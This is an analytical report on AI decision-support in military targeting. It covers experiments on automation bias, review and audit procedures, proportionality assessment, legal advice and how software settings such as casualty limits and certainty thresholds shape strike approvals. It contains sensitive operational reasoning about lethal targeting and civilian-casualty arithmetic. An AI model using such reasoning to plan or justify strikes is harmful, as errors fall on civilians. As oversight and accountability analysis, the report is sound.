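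Researchers studied automation bias for decades before armies used today's AI, and one of their findings suggests that better software may not solve the problem. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A system that is wrong one time in ten regularly reminds its users to check its output, but if it is wrong only one time in 500, they may have stopped checking by the time an error matters.

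In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults from the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, and cities in China and Russia. The bias varied with people's background in AI in a way that resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners who know a little are overconfident. Across the whole sample, people were also more likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as well tested.

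In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin used the same experiment as the basis for a study at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared these 236 cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

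Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, judging by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without time pressure and learned after each whether they were right. Then they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Parts of the aircraft were obscured, and in the most difficult cases one of the three features was completely hidden.

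After answering, each participant usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change the answer. To vary how much confidence the adviser seemed to deserve, the researchers described it as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or still being tested and trained. The advice was correct or incorrect at random. In a control condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and they received no advice and no chance to change their answer.

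The main results were as follows:

| Measure | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, all conditions | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
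| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

(Elsewhere in the study, summary tables put the overall rate of changed answers at 23% for the public and 14% for cadets. The gap between the groups is similar.)

The last two rows measure automation bias in the easier rounds only, because participants could see enough in those rounds to check the advice. The public followed wrong AI advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds, and the cadets in 20 of 516. The estimates in the last row come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and trust in AI. They are about twice the raw rates, mainly because they leave out rounds in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. The 95% confidence intervals, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, do not overlap, so the difference between the groups is unlikely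 to be due to chance.

The cadets were more inclined than the public to think that AI had many beneficial uses. But they tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the public tended to agree. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person mattered little to either group.

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was common, at about 45% in both groups. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, 236 cadets would have received advice about 519 times, almost exactly the 516 rounds analyzed. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer may therefore have counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence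 in one's own answer.

The result on automation bias is more solid, but the reason for it is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI made the cadets more careful, but they acknowledge that the study cannot prove this. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries and answered the survey three years earlier. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct answers in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. The public's score was close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the statistical model does not adjust for nationality or the year of the survey.

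The task also differed greatly from work in a targeting cell. The survey took about 12 minutes, so it could not show how people perform in the tenth hour of a shift. No commander was waiting for an answer, none of the aircraft was civilian, and mistakes could not kill anyone. The experiment could not detect errors of omission either.

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They did not test serving targeting staff, and they call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches and officers later in their careers.

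The Pentagon is well placed to run such a test. Its chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that the Maven team had put engineers with troops to study their work and build tools that "amplify human judgment". Stanley reported a fourfold increase in users and an eightfold increase in daily AI data consumption. Those figures show that troops use the system heavily, but to find out whether it amplifies their judgement, the engineers would have to count how many bad nominations the troops reject.

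### When a second reviewer helps

One response to automation bias is to have two people approve each target. As with a second source of evidence, this helps more if the two people make different mistakes.

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. One reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, so 20 wrong targets get through. A second reviewer who works independently and also misses a fifth would let through only 4 of those 20. But if both reviewers trust the same faulty record, the second may miss all 20.

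Real staffs probably fall between these two cases. If the faulty record accounts for 10 of the 20 missed errors, the second reviewer catches none of those and 8 of the other 10, so 12 wrong targets remain. Adding a second reviewer also means that more genuine targets are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the sound nominations, the force loses 45 of its 900 genuine targets with one reviewer and about 88 with two.

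A commander can test how independently two reviewers work by planting 100 known errors among the target nominations in an exercise and comparing which ones each reviewer misses. If each misses 20 and their mistakes are unrelated, about 4 errors should get past both. If 15 get past both, the second reviewer has caught only 5 of the 20 that the first missed, and the commander needs to find out why. The reviewers may rely on the same database or have taken the same training course. The second reviewer may also see the first one's approval and assume the work is done, which is easy to fix by hiding the approval.

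The House bill's requirement for a non-AI source is a step towards independence, but a better rule would require a source that did not contribute to the nomination, whether or not that source uses AI. If software had nominated the school in Minab because of its outdated label, an officer could have found the same label in the Defense Intelligence Agency's database and considered the target verified by a non-AI source.

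### Conditions for a real check

For approval to catch errors, the officer needs time, access to evidence, training, freedom to refuse and a manageable number of cases. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Research cited by Bode shows that people defer more to automated systems under pressure and stress, which is part of the case for giving reviewers more time. The West Point experiment adds little here because every round was short, with no longer rounds for comparison. The most quoted example, the twenty seconds that officers reportedly spent on each name Lavender flagged, is disputed. Based on later reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong, and they point instead to the confidence level that Israeli commanders had accepted. If they are right, a stricter threshold would have helped more than extra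 review time.

Time does not help an officer who has nothing to examine. In the hardest rounds of the aircraft experiment, participants could not see one of the features they needed. The researchers left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias because nobody could fairly be expected to catch an error in them. Nor can an officer who sees only a name and a score of 90 for every nomination fairly be expected to catch one.

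However, explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues summarise. Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs get people to question the output and verify it independently. The officer therefore needs the dated photograph and the report that contradicts it more than an account of how the algorithm weighed its inputs.

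By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to help personnel understand the limits of these systems and to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with the idea that training works. But the nine-country experiment suggests that a short introductory course could make officers overconfident, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that even careful people relax with a reliable system. Training should therefore cover the specific mistakes the system makes, such as nominating bakeries as targets, and should continue after officers start to trust it.

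The case for letting officers refuse recommendations without penalty depends more on reasoning and staff accounts than on experiments. The cadets lost nothing by rejecting advice, whereas a targeting officer who rejects it may delay an operation or annoy a superior. The Israeli source who worked with Gospel said staff were judged by how many targets they generated. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. In that case, even an officer with no automation bias would approve bad targets.

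Commanders can use the refusal rate to check whether officers are approving wrong targets. If tests show that about 10% of a system's nominations are wrong, and the staff has approved 998 out of 1,000, then it has approved at least 98 of the roughly 100 wrong ones. The commander should ask whether officers missed the errors or saw them and kept quiet. Refusals should go to someone other than the officer's immediate superior and should not count against the officer in an appraisal.

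The evidence for limiting the number of cases per reviewer is also indirect. Bode notes that people have long been known to struggle to stay vigilant while supervising machines. Smaller staffs make this worse, because there are far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the American cell of more than two thousand that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

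No general figure for a safe caseload follows from this, so each force has to find its own. In an exercise, the commander could increase the number of nominations per shift and watch how many planted errors each reviewer misses. Suppose 10% of nominations are wrong and the results are these:

| Cases per shift | Wrong nominations | Share missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |
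| 60 | 6 | 20% | 1.2 |
| 120 | 12 | 50% | 6 |

Raising each reviewer's caseload from 30 to 120 produces four times as many decisions and twenty times as many errors. A commander who will accept one error per reviewer per shift would have to set the limit somewhat below 60 cases.

### Designing the approval step

One improvement that does not depend on the officer's character or workload is to make the officer record a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. The officer looks at the imagery, writes "bakery" or "ammunition store", and only then sees the system's classification. Any disagreement is visible, and somebody has to resolve it.

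Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is a reasonable idea, but the West Point experiment doesn't show that it works, because every participant did this and there was no comparison group. The experiment does suggest that the remedy is incomplete, since the cadets still followed an estimated 8% of wrong AI advice after committing to an answer.

In targeting, if officers see only sites that the system has nominated, they know what it recommends before they open the file. The staff could mix in an equal number of similar sites that the system did not nominate. That would double the work, so it may make sense only for targets in towns, or for a random sample used to measure how often officers and the software disagree.

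A simpler change concerns the description of the system that officers see on screen. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they had been told. But the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right than the other one.

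A label showing that software passed its tests could be meaningless if those tests took place in another region or before the software's last update. The screen should instead show the error rate for the current conditions and warn the officer when a recommendation falls outside the conditions tested.

The force can also keep planting false target nominations after the exercise, so that officers know an error could appear at any time and are told when they miss one. The software must then prevent any planted target from reaching a crew, and someone should test that safeguard before anyone relies on it.

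Finally, a nomination that nobody has reviewed before the time runs out should lapse. If it moves forward by default, the officer can stop nominations but doesn't have to approve them, which makes the procedure "human on the loop" even if it is called "human in the loop."

### The argument that people also make mistakes

All of this slows down attacks, and supporters of military AI object that caution also harms people. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, summarises their case that AI may improve awareness of the battlefield, reduce the mental burden on staff and allow a faster response. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that a commander who chooses a slower and less discriminating human process, when a more precise and tightly constrained AI tool is available, accepts avoidable deaths in order to feel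 innocent. Filler adds that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, so it is unfair to hold opacity against machines alone.

In the *Vincennes* disaster, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification.

This is a good argument against refusing all AI in targeting. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until there are rules and guarantees. How many useful tools that would block depends on what counts as a basis. A broad reading could rule out a tool that helps show an aircraft is civilian, while a narrower one would stop software from nominating people as targets but still let staff use it to search for schools near a target.

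However, this does not justify quick approval, and Filler does not claim that it does. He writes that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is "ethically indistinguishable from ordering fires based on an unverified report". The idea that machines make up for human weaknesses does not justify quick approval either. Bode points out that dividing work between people and machines on that basis creates new weaknesses, including lapses in vigilance.

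Whether slower approval saves lives overall depends on the targets. In the example of 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong, a hasty review might miss 50 of the errors and a careful one 20. The careful review would then prevent 30 mistaken strikes, saving 60 lives if each strike would have killed two people. The hasty review would save more lives only if delaying strikes on the 900 genuine targets led to more than 60 deaths, or more than one for every 15 targets. That is implausible for warehouses and runways, but quite possible for rocket launchers firing on a town.

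As with verification, the commander can reserve the faster procedure for targets that cannot wait. Suppose 50 of the nominations are for launchers, 5 of them mistaken, and each delay in striking one of the 45 real launchers leads to two deaths. A hasty review of those 50 saves 90 lives but lets through one or two more mistakes than a careful review would, killing about three people. The other 950 nominations can wait for the careful review, which prevents more than 28 mistaken strikes among them. Before the operation, the commander can write down which kinds of target qualify for the faster procedure, and afterwards check how many of the targets approved that way were urgent.

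## Proportionality, ethical restraint and legal advice

A target can pass every check described so far and still be unlawful to attack. Even if a building is an ammunition store and the approving officer has seen good evidence of that, the commander must decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software now supplies much of what commanders read before making that decision.

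### Two quantities without a common unit

A proportionality assessment compares expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage with the anticipated military advantage, such as delaying an enemy brigade by a day or stopping an artillery battery from firing. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) quotes the US Law of War Manual's caution that this comparison "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis".

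The military advantage of an attack also depends on plans that few people know. According to the Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality*, the advantage cannot be speculative but need not be immediate, and the manual lets a commander judge it "in the full context of the war strategy". Destroying a bridge might matter mainly because it draws enemy engineers away from a landing elsewhere. An analyst or a program without information about the landing cannot correctly judge the value of destroying the bridge.

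Harm is easier to estimate. The American programs that Vestner describes simulate a weapon's effects many times, estimate how many non-combatants are in an area, and use the vehicles present to infer what kind of people live there. Palantir's Target Workbench can search reports and other unsorted material for signs of civilians near a target, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* explains. Data on people's movements can also show when a street is emptiest.

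Estimates of civilian harm can be badly wrong. A count based on phone signals misses small children, and a blast model may leave out the harm to a hospital that loses its water when a pipe under a bridge breaks. Better data can reduce such errors, but it cannot establish how many lives would have to be saved to justify a day's delay.

Even counting expected civilian deaths involves judgement. Provost and Wijenayake, in *Collateral kids*, argue that harm to a child must weigh more than harm to an adult, so two estimates of five deaths may not carry equal weight. Earlier versions of the American manual indicated that commanders need not count civilians in or near a military objective. Just Security reports that the Pentagon has removed those passages. A program still following the old rule would leave out the workers in an arms factory and show the commander a lower number.

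### Five deaths at two bridges

In a hypothetical case, two bridges are both military objectives. The northern one is the only crossing for an enemy armoured column that will reach a surrounded garrison of 900 soldiers by morning unless the bridge is destroyed. The southern one carries a weekly supply truck to a border post, and the truck could use a ford twenty minutes away. The software forecasts that attacking either bridge would kill five civilians, all from families living beside the approach road.

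The commander first has to look for a way to spare the five civilians, such as using a smaller bomb or striking at a different hour. If nothing works, a commander could reasonably accept the five deaths at the northern bridge but should find them excessive at the southern one. The estimates are the same for both bridges, but the enemy could do more with the northern bridge if it stayed up.

Under a fixed limit on expected civilian deaths, known as a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, both attacks are handled the same way. If a local commander may approve strikes with up to five expected deaths, the commander can approve both. If the limit is four, both need approval from a higher headquarters, and the column may cross while a staff officer is still reviewing the strike on the northern bridge. These limits bring senior attention to the deadliest strikes, but they become dangerous when officers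 assume that any strike below the limit is proportionate.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, cites an anonymous Israeli operator who told +972 Magazine that the military could, without special permission, bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if the strike killed 20 civilians. Under such a rule, the permitted number of civilian deaths is the same for a strike on a new recruit as for one on an experienced platoon leader.

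An average also doesn't show the risk of a much higher death toll. Five expected deaths could mean that five people will almost certainly die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of killing 50 people in a shelter. Expected deaths also add up across strikes. After 200 strikes with five expected deaths each, a force should expect to have killed 1,000 civilians, although nobody approved more than five expected deaths at a time.

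### Whether numbers displace judgement

Dorsey argues that military staffs were already treating proportionality as arithmetic, and that AI speeds this up. One mechanism is anchoring, in which people's later judgements stay too close to the first number they see. A commander who has read an estimate of five deaths may settle near five even after learning that a second family has moved in. Commanders may also assume that the software has accounted for everything relevant, and lose the skill of making the assessment themselves. Human Rights Watch similarly warns against replacing the qualitative judgements the law requires with statistical inference.

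These effects are plausible, but Dorsey's paper reports no experiment on proportionality decisions. A military could test for anchoring by giving officers the same target file with different initial estimates of civilian harm, then giving them all the same corrected estimate. If the officers who first saw a low estimate still approved the strike more often, that would show anchoring.

Vestner expects AI to make the law more objective, because programmers need precise values where treaties use words such as "doubt" and "excessive". He describes a computational model by Zurek and colleagues that assigns numerical weights to civilian harm and to elements of military advantage, such as gaining ground and preserving the attacker's own troops. The model treats harm as excessive if it outweighs the advantage.

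When software calculates proportionality, whoever sets the weight given to each death can determine the result. In a simplified example, an attack has an advantage score of 12 and an estimated five deaths. If each death counts for 2 points, the harm is 10 and the attack is acceptable. If each death counts for 3, the harm is 15 and the attack is excessive.

Experts do not agree on how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested how people apply proportionality. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts and officers understood the principle and responded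 to the relevant facts, but their answers did not converge. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the researchers had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient linking military value to permitted deaths, but that they couldn't.

This result weakens the case for leaving everything to human judgement, since civilians' protection may depend on which officer is on duty. Software would at least treat similar cases the same way. But the disagreement also means there is no agreed set of correct answers for training or testing the software. It would apply one group's values consistently, so if those values were too permissive, they would affect every strike.

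Model scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the battlefield. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated a human operator and an AI agent spending an hour planning how to suppress an air-defence network without firing at it. The operation risked cutting civilian fibre connections. The team initially found a lawful balance, but under high uncertainty the military advantage score fell below zero while expected civilian harm stayed high. The score fell partly because the model tied advantage to authority, which is a poor measure of how dangerous the air defences were.

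The case for using AI to estimate civilian harm is much stronger than the case for letting it judge proportionality. The Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) mentions the hope that AI will model collateral damage more precisely. If a model shows that a street is empty at four in the morning, the commander can attack then and avoid deaths that he or she might have accepted on a cruder estimate. To limit anchoring, before seeing the casualty estimate the commander could write down what the attack should achieve, in terms specific enough for others to question, such as "stops the column reaching the garrison tonight". The software should then show a range of possible deaths and what the estimate leaves out, without labelling the attack proportionate.

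### The reasonable commander

Because nobody can look up the right answer, a commander is judged on how they decided, compared with what a competent commander, acting in good faith, would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. The *Final Report to the Prosecutor* on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, written for the international tribunal on the former Yugoslavia, used this "reasonable military commander" standard. The standard leaves room for disagreement in close cases, such as a bridge whose destruction would delay the column by only two hours, but it does not protect a commander who never asked what the attack would achieve.

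AI changes what information is available to commanders. In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, examines counterfire, meaning attacks on enemy artillery. She asks whether commanders still assess information in good faith if they fail to understand or use a system built to reduce uncertainty. She concludes that they must learn how such systems work but need not accept every recommendation. In her view, the legal risk is greatest when a commander accepts a recommendation in which the proportionality assessment seems already settled.

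A commander can act unreasonably either by ignoring software that estimates civilian harm or by trusting it. If the software indicates that a shelter is full, the commander needs a good reason to disregard that. If it forecasts two civilian deaths and a liaison officer then reports that forty displaced people have arrived, no reasonable commander would keep relying on that forecast.

Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if fast, automated targeting becomes normal, it may gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, so that they accept more civilian harm as an honest mistake. For example, an officer who spends one minute on a strike looks careless if colleagues usually spend an hour, but not if they usually spend thirty seconds.

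The standard does not have to slip in this way, because a common practice can still be unreasonable. Courts have sometimes found a whole industry's customs negligent. A military court or inquiry could compare the commander with one who took the time the operation allowed, and could ask what the commander knew about the tool. A commander who had read that the tool undercounts people in towns could not reasonably rely on its count in a town.

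### Legal advice before the first strike

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level on how to apply the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on what to teach the troops about them. The article does not require a lawyer to clear each strike or the commander to follow the advice.

For a planned strike, the legal adviser can ask what the attack should achieve, whether planners have looked for a less harmful option, and where the casualty estimate came from. The adviser can also tell the commander when an attack would clearly be excessive. If reasonable commanders could disagree about whether it would be, the commander decides.

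Lawyers who review strikes one at a time can miss an error in the software's settings. Suppose a program is set to count four people in each house, based on a pre-war census, and estimates that a strike on a neighbouring target would kill three of them. The local limit is five, so the lawyer raises no objection. But displaced relatives have moved in, and each house now holds eight people. The expected toll is actually six per strike, which is over the limit, so each strike should have gone to a higher headquarters. Over 200 such strikes, the force would expect 600 deaths and cause about 1,200. A lawyer could have prevented this by asking about the household figure once, before the first strike.

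Ezekannagha recommends that units name the people responsible for these systems at each level of command, check the inputs regularly, and specify who may change damage-estimation settings, no-strike lists and limits derived from the rules of engagement. If units neglect this maintenance, she warns, violations can become systemic even though individual commanders act in good faith. She leaves the details to each unit. One workable division would be:

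| Setting | What it decides | Who approves it | When to review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty needed to nominate a person or object | How much doubt blocks a nomination | The operation's commander, on written legal advice | Before each operation, and after any change of region or software |
| People assumed per building | The forecast of deaths | The head of damage estimation, with a lawyer | Weekly, and whenever many civilians move |
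| Deaths that send a case upward | Who makes the decision | The authority that issued the rules of engagement | At each new phase of the operation |
| Kinds of target the system may propose | Whom and what it searches for | The operation's commander, on written legal advice | At each new phase, and when the enemy changes its methods |

Neither the manufacturer nor a technician installing an update should make these choices. Subordinate units could make a setting stricter on their own authority but would need permission to relax it. This would let them add restrictions quickly, although a unit under fire may sometimes have to wait for permission it ought to have.

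Lawyers also need to see what a certainty threshold does in practice. Vestner gives 80% as an example of a threshold above which a force might consider a person's status no longer in doubt. If a system rates 1,000 people as exactly 80% likely to be combatants and its probabilities are accurate, about 200 of them are civilians. Before anyone approves the threshold, an engineer could rerun last week's nominations at 80% and at 95%, and give the lawyer the files of the people nominated only at 80%. Lawyers can judge whether those files leave doubt more easily than they can judge a percentage.

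Difficult strikes still need legal advice after the settings are approved. No default could have settled the case of the northern bridge, for example. But lawyers have more time for such decisions if they have already examined the assumptions that all the cases share.

### Ethical objections beyond the law

Some critics would object to these systems even if every attack were lawful. Dorsey warns that casualty limits risk reducing civilians to "mere data points, rather than living, breathing beings", and that people who stop seeing civilians as human may find civilian deaths easier to accept. AI could increase this detachment by producing more numbers more quickly.

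Armies estimated expected deaths long before AI, and these estimates can protect people. A commander who reads that a strike is expected to kill five people at least knows that somebody lives near the target. The objection that AI reduces people to numbers has more force against software that scores individuals as possible targets, because a person may die for resembling other people. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), by Anna Rosalie Greipl, gives the example of a disabled civilian whose way of walking does not appear in the training data. A system that looks for threatening movement could flag this person, and a hurried officer might agree.

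Another objection is that killing requires accountable deliberation. Someone should think about the particular deaths an attack may cause, have reasons for accepting them, and be able to give those reasons to the survivors. Software cannot feel the seriousness of the decision or answer for it. If an officer merely confirms its output, perhaps nobody has deliberated.

Defenders can reply that war has never met this standard. Gunners have shelled map squares without thinking about each person there, and frightened or vengeful soldiers deliberate badly. Greipl agrees that the law's ideal decision-maker, free of emotion and bias, does not exist. But she argues that software is not a neutral replacement because it reflects its developers' assumptions. She sees more promise in tools that help commanders notice and manage their emotions.

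Past failures to deliberate do not justify designing a process that leaves no room for deliberation. The objection applies to some tools more than others, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues for judging particular systems instead of AI in general. A map of clinics gives a commander more to consider, while a queue of names that an officer must clear at twenty seconds each leaves almost no time to think.

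Because experts disagree, the philosophical article *In Bello Proportionality* proposes using virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character more than on rules. The question would then be whether the commander cared enough about the civilians to look for another way. Character is hard to verify, but actions such as postponing an attack or using a smaller bomb are evidence of it. The legal scholar Amichai Cohen reaches a similar practical conclusion in the Israel Democracy Institute's article. Since nobody agrees on the number, he would focus on the steps a force takes before an attack and on how it investigates harm afterwards.

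### Keeping extra restraint in software

Rules of engagement can forbid attacks that the law permits. A government might forbid any attack expected to kill civilians during a peacekeeping mission, or rule out strikes near a religious site during a festival. It may want to keep the support of the population or an ally, or think that the deaths would be wrong.

Software can turn an ethical restraint into a mere preference without anyone deciding to drop it. Suppose the rules ban strikes within 200 metres of a hospital, but developers code the ban as a 30-point penalty in the target ranking. A command post inside that zone that scores 95 would fall to 65 and still rank above a depot with 60. If the developers had coded the rule as a ban, the command post would be left off the list of targets available for attack, and only a person with authority to grant exceptions could add it.

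Software can also permit strikes that a commander has forbidden if staff are slow to update it. If a commander lowers the casualty limit from five to zero on Monday but the software keeps the old limit until Thursday, for three days it will mark forbidden strikes as permitted. Staff should therefore change the setting as soon as the order is issued, then enter a fictitious target with one expected death and confirm that the system blocks it. Until that test succeeds, officers should apply the new limit by hand.

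*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may operate without communications, faster than a commander can intervene, and alongside allied systems. Such a system needs its restrictions before deployment. Allies also have to agree on whose rules apply, since otherwise a force that refuses to strike a target could pass it to a partner with looser rules. Attaching the original restriction to the shared target file would at least make the partner's choice deliberate.

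Officers also need to be able to use less force than the software proposes. Ezekannagha argues that if operators cannot change a fire command generated by the system, the system effectively makes the legal determination, even though a person formally authorises it. An officer who receives a proposal for six rounds should be able to fire two, or none. Rules cannot anticipate every reason for holding back, so if a funeral procession is crossing the northern bridge and the column is still hours away, the officer should be able to wait even if no rule covers that case.

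## Records, audits and assessment of strikes

A commander can think carefully about a single target, such as a bridge, but not about every strike in a campaign like the one in Iran, which averaged about 340 a day. Five minutes on each would add up to more than 28 hours for one day's strikes. To know whether thousands of decisions were lawful, a commander has to rely on records of how staff made them, audits of a sample, and investigations of what the strikes did.

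### What a decision record should contain

A decision record is a stored account of what a system recommended, on what data, and what people did with it. Staff should create it as they decide, because people who already know that a strike went wrong will remember their reasons differently. If software had nominated the warehouse beside the clinic, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the warehouse | What an auditor can find |
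|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | Version 4.2; nominates at 80% or above; searches for protected places within 500 metres | Whether testers approved this version and these settings for the region |
| Data sources and their dates | Informant's report, 9 days old; satellite image, 2 days; clinic's no-strike entry, 14 months | Outdated evidence, and sources that share one origin |
| Recommendation and stated confidence | Ammunition store, 86% | Whether such nominations prove right about 86% of the time |
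| Contrary evidence | A farm cooperative rented the building last year | Whether the reviewer saw the doubt and somebody resolved it |
| Reviewer | Name, training, ninth hour of shift, 41st case | Overwork, missing training, or one person who approves nearly everything |
| Time taken | Opened 14:02, decided 14:19, imagery open for 6 minutes | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file |
| Decision and reasons | Approved for night only; trucks unloaded crates on three nights | Whether the evidence supports the reasons |

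The settings of a software check are easy to overlook. A Palantir engineer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine says the company's software searches a circle around a proposed target for protected places. The search always includes the global no-strike list, but commanders choose the other lists and the radius. An entry that reads "check passed" could therefore describe a search of five lists within 500 metres, or of only the no-strike list within 50 metres.

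The hardest field to complete in a strike record is contrary evidence, because officers cannot list what they never saw. The software should save everything it retrieved about the site and log which items the officer opened. An auditor could then tell whether an officer ignored a note about a school or never received it.

Staff need to record rejected target nominations as well as approved ones. If they record only approvals, nobody can calculate a rejection rate or discover that the system has proposed the same clinic four times.

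Keeping these records takes officers little time because software can fill in most of the fields. If writing the reasons takes one minute, 340 strikes a day require less than six hours of writing across the whole staff. A greater danger is that officers will paste the same sentence into many records. An auditor who finds "imagery confirms military use" in 400 files should treat those approvals as having no stated reason. The force should also store the records outside the unit that made the decisions, and add corrections without erasing the original entries. Because a full record may expose an informant, the force should limit who can read it, but the record should still include the source.

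In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025), Persi Paoli and Afina note that NATO members have committed themselves to traceability in military AI, and that the American directive on autonomous weapons calls for auditable systems. Neither standard specifies what the record of a targeting decision must contain, and the directive covers target-list software only in part. Persi Paoli and Afina propose that AI systems generate detailed audit trails and that operations rooms log all orders about the systems' use. Pilots and cyber operators already keep similar logs, so the proposal would require little change in military culture.

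Responsible Statecraft proposes that reviews after a strike be required to disclose the algorithm's role. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and proposes registering every AI system under an identified legal person, then checking each of the system's actions against the applicable law as it happens. This check could block a strike outside an authorised area, but it could not detect that a building labelled as a barracks is a school. The proposal lists empirical validation among its open questions.

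### Measures that can mislead

A commander can watch several figures from these records every day, although all of them can look good for bad reasons.

A low rejection rate may mean that the system is good or that the reviewers are inattentive. Two units might each reject 2% of nominations, but in the first the system is wrong about 2% of the time and reviewers catch nearly every error, while in the second it is wrong 12% of the time and they catch one error in six. Planting known errors among the nominations reveals the difference. Given 30 such errors, the first unit might reject 29 and the second only 5. If reviewers seldom reject sound nominations, dividing the second unit's 2% rejection rate by the one-sixth of planted errors it caught gives the system's error rate of 12%.

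An average review time can hide hurried decisions. If a staff spends 12 minutes on each of 90 desert radar stations and 2 minutes on each of 10 buildings in a town, the average is 11 minutes. The commander should look at the shortest reviews and at the times for each kind of target. Officers who know they are being timed may also leave a file open while they do something else, so the record should show what they opened.

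A file may contain a two-day-old photograph of a building whose military label is ten years old. Staff should measure the age of the evidence from the date someone last confirmed what the building is, and copying an entry into a new database must not reset that date.

Comparing forecast with assessed civilian harm can test the damage estimates, but only over many strikes. A strike forecast to kill three civilians may kill none or ten even if the method is sound. If assessed deaths across 200 strikes fall far below the forecasts, the analysts may have made cautious estimates, or investigators may have missed deaths because they didn't search the rubble.

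Commanders should also avoid turning these figures into goals. A staff required to reject 5% of nominations will find 5% to reject, and the rate will then provide no information about the system.

### Auditing a sample

An audit of randomly chosen cases gives firmer evidence. Suppose auditors re-examine 300 of the roughly 13,000 strikes in a campaign like the one in Iran and find no errors. They can then be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because if it were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 strikes would be only about 5% (0.99^300).

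That still allows up to 130 errors in 13,000 strikes. Lowering the limit takes far more work, as these figures show if each case takes two hours:

| Cases examined, no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Errors still possible in 13,000 strikes | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 650 | 120 |
| 300 | 1% | 130 | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 | 6,000 |

Twenty auditors would need seven and a half weeks for the largest sample. The percentages are upper limits, and the true error rate may be much lower. If the auditors find one error in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or roughly 200 strikes.

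Auditors must draw cases at random from the complete list of strikes, because a unit that chooses its own files will choose tidy ones. They should also sample dangerous categories of strike separately. If 5% of strikes were in towns, a general sample of 300 would include only about 15 of them. Even if all 15 were sound, the error rate for town strikes could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. If auditors sampled 300 town strikes separately and found no errors, that limit would fall below 1%.

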